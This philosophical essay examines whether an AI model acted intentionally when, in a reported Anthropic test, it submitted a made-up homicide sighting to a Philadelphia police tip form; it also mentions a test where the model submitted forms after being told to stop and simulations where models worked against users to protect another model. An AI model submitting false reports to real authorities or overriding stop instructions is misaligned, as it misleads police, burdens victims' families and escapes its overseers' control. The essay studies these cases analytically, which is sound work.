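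The tip went to a spam folder and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay that the police called unacceptable. The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". In PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), a police spokesman says that staff review every tip before anyone follows it up, and treat it as a lead rather than a fact. Anthropic stopped the automated test and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

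### Who did not intend it

Anthropic calls the act unintended, and its staff did not mean to send the police a false report. They meant to test a model, much like the man in Aristotle's example who meant to show how a catapult worked and fired it by accident. Whether the model intended the act is a separate question, since a servant can intend a lie that his master never asked for.

Anscombe would begin by listing descriptions of what the model was doing. It was filling in and submitting a form, apparently to perform an example task. It was also sending the police a tip, telling them something false and perhaps trying to deceive them. These last descriptions might belong to the series under which its action was intentional, as poisoning the household did for the man at the pump, or they might be like casting a shadow on the rockery, which he did without meaning to.

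| Description | What would make it intentional | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a form | The model's steps aimed at submission, and it would have tried again if the form had failed | The form arrived, with text that fitted the page |
| Performing an example task | The model treated the form as a way to carry out its instructions | The instructions, and Anthropic's reading of the transcript |
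| Sending the police a tip | The model took the form to be live and the police to be its readers | The wording, which addresses the police |
| Telling the police something false | The model put the sighting forward as true while registering that it had made it up | The page described no suspect |
| Trying to deceive the police | The model wanted somebody to believe in the sighting | The blank contact fields, and Anthropic's reading of the transcript |

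Based on the transcript, Anthropic judged that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view. The blank fields fit that reading, since someone trying to deceive the police would be unlikely to ask for a call without leaving a number. If Anthropic is right, the model intentionally submitted the form and performed an example task, but did not try to deceive.

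It is harder to say whether the model intentionally sent the police a tip. It may have mistaken a working form for a practice one, like Aristotle's man who thinks that a sharp spear has a protective button on its point. In another test, Search Engine Journal reports, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In that test it did not know that it was submitting anything. In the Philadelphia case it probably knew that it was submitting a form, but may not have known that a false report would go to people who investigate murders. Or it may have registered this and ignored it. It would then be like the man who pumps poisoned water into a house and says he was only doing his job, who in Anscombe's view poisons the household knowingly but not intentionally.

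The model's own explanation would not settle the matter, because such explanations often fail to match what happened inside a model. The Russian-language *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) relays a warning from Anthropic that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its explanations alone. But researchers can put a model back in the same situation many times and change one thing, which they cannot do with a person. They could add a note to a copy of the page saying that detectives read every submission. If the model then stopped, it had probably not been trying to reach detectives. If it went on, they could tell it that the tip had gone to a spam folder and see whether it tried again, much as Anscombe suggested telling the man at the pump that the poison was too old to work. They could also look in the model's internal activity for signs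 that it represented the form as an exercise. Press accounts of the incident mention no such experiments.

### Goals set by someone else

Some critics would reject all five descriptions, arguing that a language model's goals come from other people. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, apart from any randomness that developers build in. Rehak concludes that they are tools, and that calling them agents distracts people from the companies and authorities that use them.

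Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also doubt that AI agents have genuine agency. They point out that philosophers usually explain actions by mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that nobody knows whether AI systems have such states in the traditional sense. This doubt does not depend on where a machine's goals come from, so it would apply equally to a machine that had invented all its own goals.

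Rehak's argument depends on what it means to set a goal. If it means specifying the goal, then no person set the goal of reporting a sighting near that street, because Anthropic's staff asked for example tasks and the model came up with this one. Anthropic has also described simulations in which models acted against a user's instructions to pursue something the user did not want, such as protecting another model.

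Alternatively, "setting" a goal could mean causing it in any way, such as by choosing the training data. In that sense, people set all the model's goals, including the unwelcome ones. But parents, teachers and employers also set many of a person's goals in this sense, and on Aquinas's view nature sets the ultimate one. As his reply about God implies, a principle can be intrinsic even if something outside caused it. So if "setting" means specifying, the argument has a false premise, and if it means causing, the argument would also show that people are not agents.

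Rehak could still rely on other conditions. List would reply to the point about determinism that a system can have alternatives at the level of its beliefs and goals even if its circuits have none. The Sokoban network's routes and the language model's planned rhymes are evidence against Rehak's claim that such systems have no internal representation. The requirement of a conscious decision is harder to answer, but it is separate from the question of who chose the goal.

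Rehak also observes that manufacturers modify systems that do not serve their purposes, which makes the systems look like tools. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). An employer can send a rude clerk on a course but cannot directly change what he cares about. Anthropic therefore has more power over the model's future goals than an employer has over a clerk's, but this does not show that the model was pursuing no goal in July.

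### A saw and a servant

Aquinas's distinction between principal agents and instruments seems better suited to the critics' purpose. In question 18 of the First Part (in English at New Advent), he says that a principal agent acts through its own form, while an instrument acts by virtue of the principal agent's form and only carries out the action. When a carpenter saws boards for a table, the design is in the carpenter's mind and the saw contributes only its ability to cut, so the table is the carpenter's work.

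Aristotle imagined tools that could do their work on command, or by anticipating what was wanted, and said that masters would then not need slaves. Mitchell and colleagues quote this as an early idea of an artificial agent. It implies that a good enough tool could do everything a servant does, so if a servant is more than a tool, the difference must be in how the servant does the work.

Suppose a master orders a servant to write to the magistrate and leaves the wording to him. Whether the servant thinks the letter is a good idea or only wants to keep his job, he makes it his aim to get the letter written and chooses each sentence with that in mind. He is the master's instrument with respect to the letter's purpose, especially if nobody has told him what that purpose is. But he is the principal agent of the sentences, because they come from a form that is in him and was never in the master.

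Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have been in a similar position, since nobody at Anthropic had the words of the tip in mind. The model fitted its message to the page by naming a street it had found there, and to its readers by asking them to get in touch, so something in the model was guiding its choice of words. A critic could object that a carpenter whose saw slips and cuts his thumb didn't have the cut in mind either, and nobody calls the saw an agent, but nothing about the saw was directed at the thumb.

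Adopting an order also requires being able to give it up. A servant who has made the letter his own aim can abandon it if he realises that it will send an innocent neighbour to prison. A false sighting in Philadelphia could have had a similar result. If the model would have abandoned the task on noticing this danger, it was treating the task as one thing to weigh against others, as the servant does. If it would have continued anyway, it chose its means without questioning its end, as the chess program does.

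### Thomist arguments against machine agency

Some modern followers of Aquinas think that no such experiment could make a machine an agent in the full sense. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, denies that AI could acquire human virtues, which Aquinas understood as stable dispositions to act well. Tabaczek gives two main reasons. The first is that intellect and free will are powers of an immaterial soul, which nobody can build out of matter. The second is that a machine is a sophisticated aggregate of parts. Its goals come from its engineers' program and are accidental to it, whereas a living thing's goals belong to its nature. If training gave a machine new dispositions that looked like goals of its own, Tabaczek would still trace them to principles that engineers had introduced.

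The argument about the soul does not show that machines cannot act at all. Aquinas thought a sheep had no immaterial intellect, but he still counted its running as voluntary, though imperfectly so. A machine without such an intellect could not deliberate as a person does, but it might still act in the imperfectly voluntary way a sheep does. Tabaczek himself allows that machines could have "artificial" counterparts of virtues such as prudence, and mentions a medical system that judges well which treatment a patient needs.

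The argument about aggregates is a stronger objection, because it would separate the machine from the sheep as well. According to this argument, a sheep's heart and legs are parts of one living thing, while a computer's chips are the same things inside the computer as they are on a shelf. Tabaczek calls a machine's direction towards goals "teleonomy", a word for behaviour directed by a program. But the biologist Ernst Mayr favoured the word for living things, and Tabaczek quotes him as saying that an organism acting on its genetic code is no more purposive than a suitably programmed computer. A Thomist would say that Mayr was wrong about organisms, but the argument then depends on Aristotle's theory that a living thing has a single form that makes it one substance. Someone who doesn't accept that theory has little reason to think that a goal must belong to a substance to guide a movement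 from within.

Even within that theory, Aquinas requires only an intrinsic principle and some knowledge of the end in question 6. A Thomist can reply that Aquinas assumed there that the mover was one thing with one nature. He probably did, since he had no reason to consider anything like a language model, but his followers can still disagree about whether he needed the assumption.

Theologians and philosophers working with the Vatican wrote *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, with Paul Scherz and Brian Patrick Green as editors. The book focuses on choice. It argues that people deliberate about their ends, as when they adopt children or go on hunger strike, whereas for an AI "the ends are never at stake, only the means". It holds that an AI cannot choose a different task or refuse the one it has,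 and compares it to the natural bodies that Aquinas described as acting always, or nearly always, in the same way.

Taken literally, the claim about refusal is false, because language models often refuse requests. The book's reply would presumably be that developers trained them to refuse, so the refusal is part of the program. But a soldier who will not fire on civilians may also be acting on what his parents taught him, and he has still refused. A better version of the claim would be that a model cannot ask whether the goals it was trained to pursue are worthwhile. Nothing in the Philadelphia case suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 asked this. Most people filling in a form at work don't seem to ask it either, though they could if something prompted them to.

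Aquinas's reply about God seems to support the case that machines can act, but the book also gives a reason for treating God and engineers differently. It argues that God transcends creation, so a man whom God causes to act still has his own free causality. An engineer is only another cause within the world, and cannot claim to leave a machine's causality intact in this way. This weakens the comparison with God. But parents and teachers are also causes within the world, and the book does not conclude that the people they bring up lack agency.

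The group's other main argument is that an AI has no conscious inner life and therefore "knows not what it does". It relies on John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a sealed room, answering Chinese questions by looking up the right characters in a book. People outside think somebody in the room understands Chinese, but the man does not. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand. Whether or not Searle is right, his story is about understanding language, and the sheep apprehends the wolf without language. Showing that even the sheep's apprehension requires experience would take a separate argument.

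### Degrees of agency and the imaginary witness

Other philosophers ask how much agency a system has, and what kind. Leonard Dung's "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2024) compares systems by how goal-directed and autonomous they are, how directly they can affect the world, how far they can plan ahead and whether they can act for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in "Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" (2025), use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They place Dung among the philosophers who base agency on intentional action and mental states, but their own account does not require human-like mental states.

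On such scales, the model that sent the tip would rank fairly high for autonomy, since it chose the task and carried it out without step-by-step guidance. It would also rank fairly high for generality, since it could work on almost any web page. Its goal was simple. These rankings help people decide how closely to supervise a system, but they would be the same whether the model was trying to deceive the police or thought the form was part of an exercise. Of all the dimensions, only Dung's question about acting for reasons is relevant to that difference.

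It is also unclear whose reasons they would be. The tip is in the first person, and the "I" who recalls seeing someone is an imaginary witness. The assistant called Claude, which had instructions to carry out, wrote in the witness's voice, and the network that produces Claude's text could continue a text in many other voices. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have discussed whether goals like these belong to the model or to a character it plays. When an actor playing Macbeth raises a dagger, Macbeth intends murder and the actor intends to give a good performance, and we can distinguish the two because the actor has a life outside the play.

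The tip included a request for the police to call, but its contact fields were blank, which is some evidence about which character was controlling the model's actions. A real witness who wanted a call would have left a number, but the assistant had instructions not to enter personal data. If that instruction is why the fields were blank, the assistant's goals controlled the form and the witness was only part of what it wrote. The fields were optional, so this is not conclusive, but researchers could check by removing the instruction and seeing whether the model fills in the fields.

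The assistant is harder to distinguish from the network than an actor is from his role. The actor could walk off the stage and pursue his own aims, but the network may have no aims besides the assistant's. If so, the assistant's goals steer the system, and calling them merely part of a performance would be misleading. They might still depend on the role. If the same network pursued quite different goals whenever somebody gave it another character to play, it would be more accurate to say that the goals belong to the assistant than to the network, much as a man's duties as a juror belong to him only while he serves.

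### Blame and moral status

Even if the model acted, it does not follow that anyone should blame it, since Aquinas reserved blame for those who can deliberate. In assessing some more serious incidents, Anthropic found "recklessness", which sounds like blame. It explained the term as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. But people also call a horse reckless without blaming it, meaning that it is dangerous to ride. To blame Claude for recklessness, one would have to show that it could have considered the danger and judged its own course of action in that light.

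Rehak worries that calling machines agents lets companies avoid responsibility. It need not, since a master can be responsible for what his servant does because the servant acts for him. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the law of agency already has rules about the authority of those who act on another's behalf. The Philadelphia police directed their complaint at Anthropic, which did not require deciding whether Claude is an agent. Like Aquinas's negligent helmsman, Anthropic could have prevented the harm and had a duty to do so. It could have forbidden the model to submit forms on real sites, and nobody else could check what the model was doing. Its staff did not know about the tip for over two months, but that would excuse Anthropic only if it had taken proper care.

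Moral status is different from the ability to act. A being has it if its interests count for its own sake, and a newborn baby has it although it can do very little. Kant tied moral status more closely to the ability to act. As the AI Research Group explains, he divided the world into persons, who are ends in themselves, and things, which have value only as means, and he put animals among the things because they act on instinct and do not give themselves laws. The group finds this classification awkward, and it is hard to believe that kicking a dog wrongs only its owner. If the dog matters because it can suffer, then a language model that acted but felt nothing would not matter in the same way.

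Some philosophers think that a being with desires has interests even if it feels nothing, and Dung raises the possibility that agency contributes to moral status. On that view, it would matter whether the model wanted anything when it sent the tip or only produced the text its task called for. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its tests on this model, includes an assessment of the model's potential welfare.

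The answer would affect what Anthropic may do about the tip. Aquinas explained hitting animals during training by the effect on their later behavior. If nothing can be good or bad for a model, the same kind of effect is enough to justify retraining it. But if the model has interests, its developers would also have to consider whether changing what it wants could harm it, even though it did nothing to deserve suffering.
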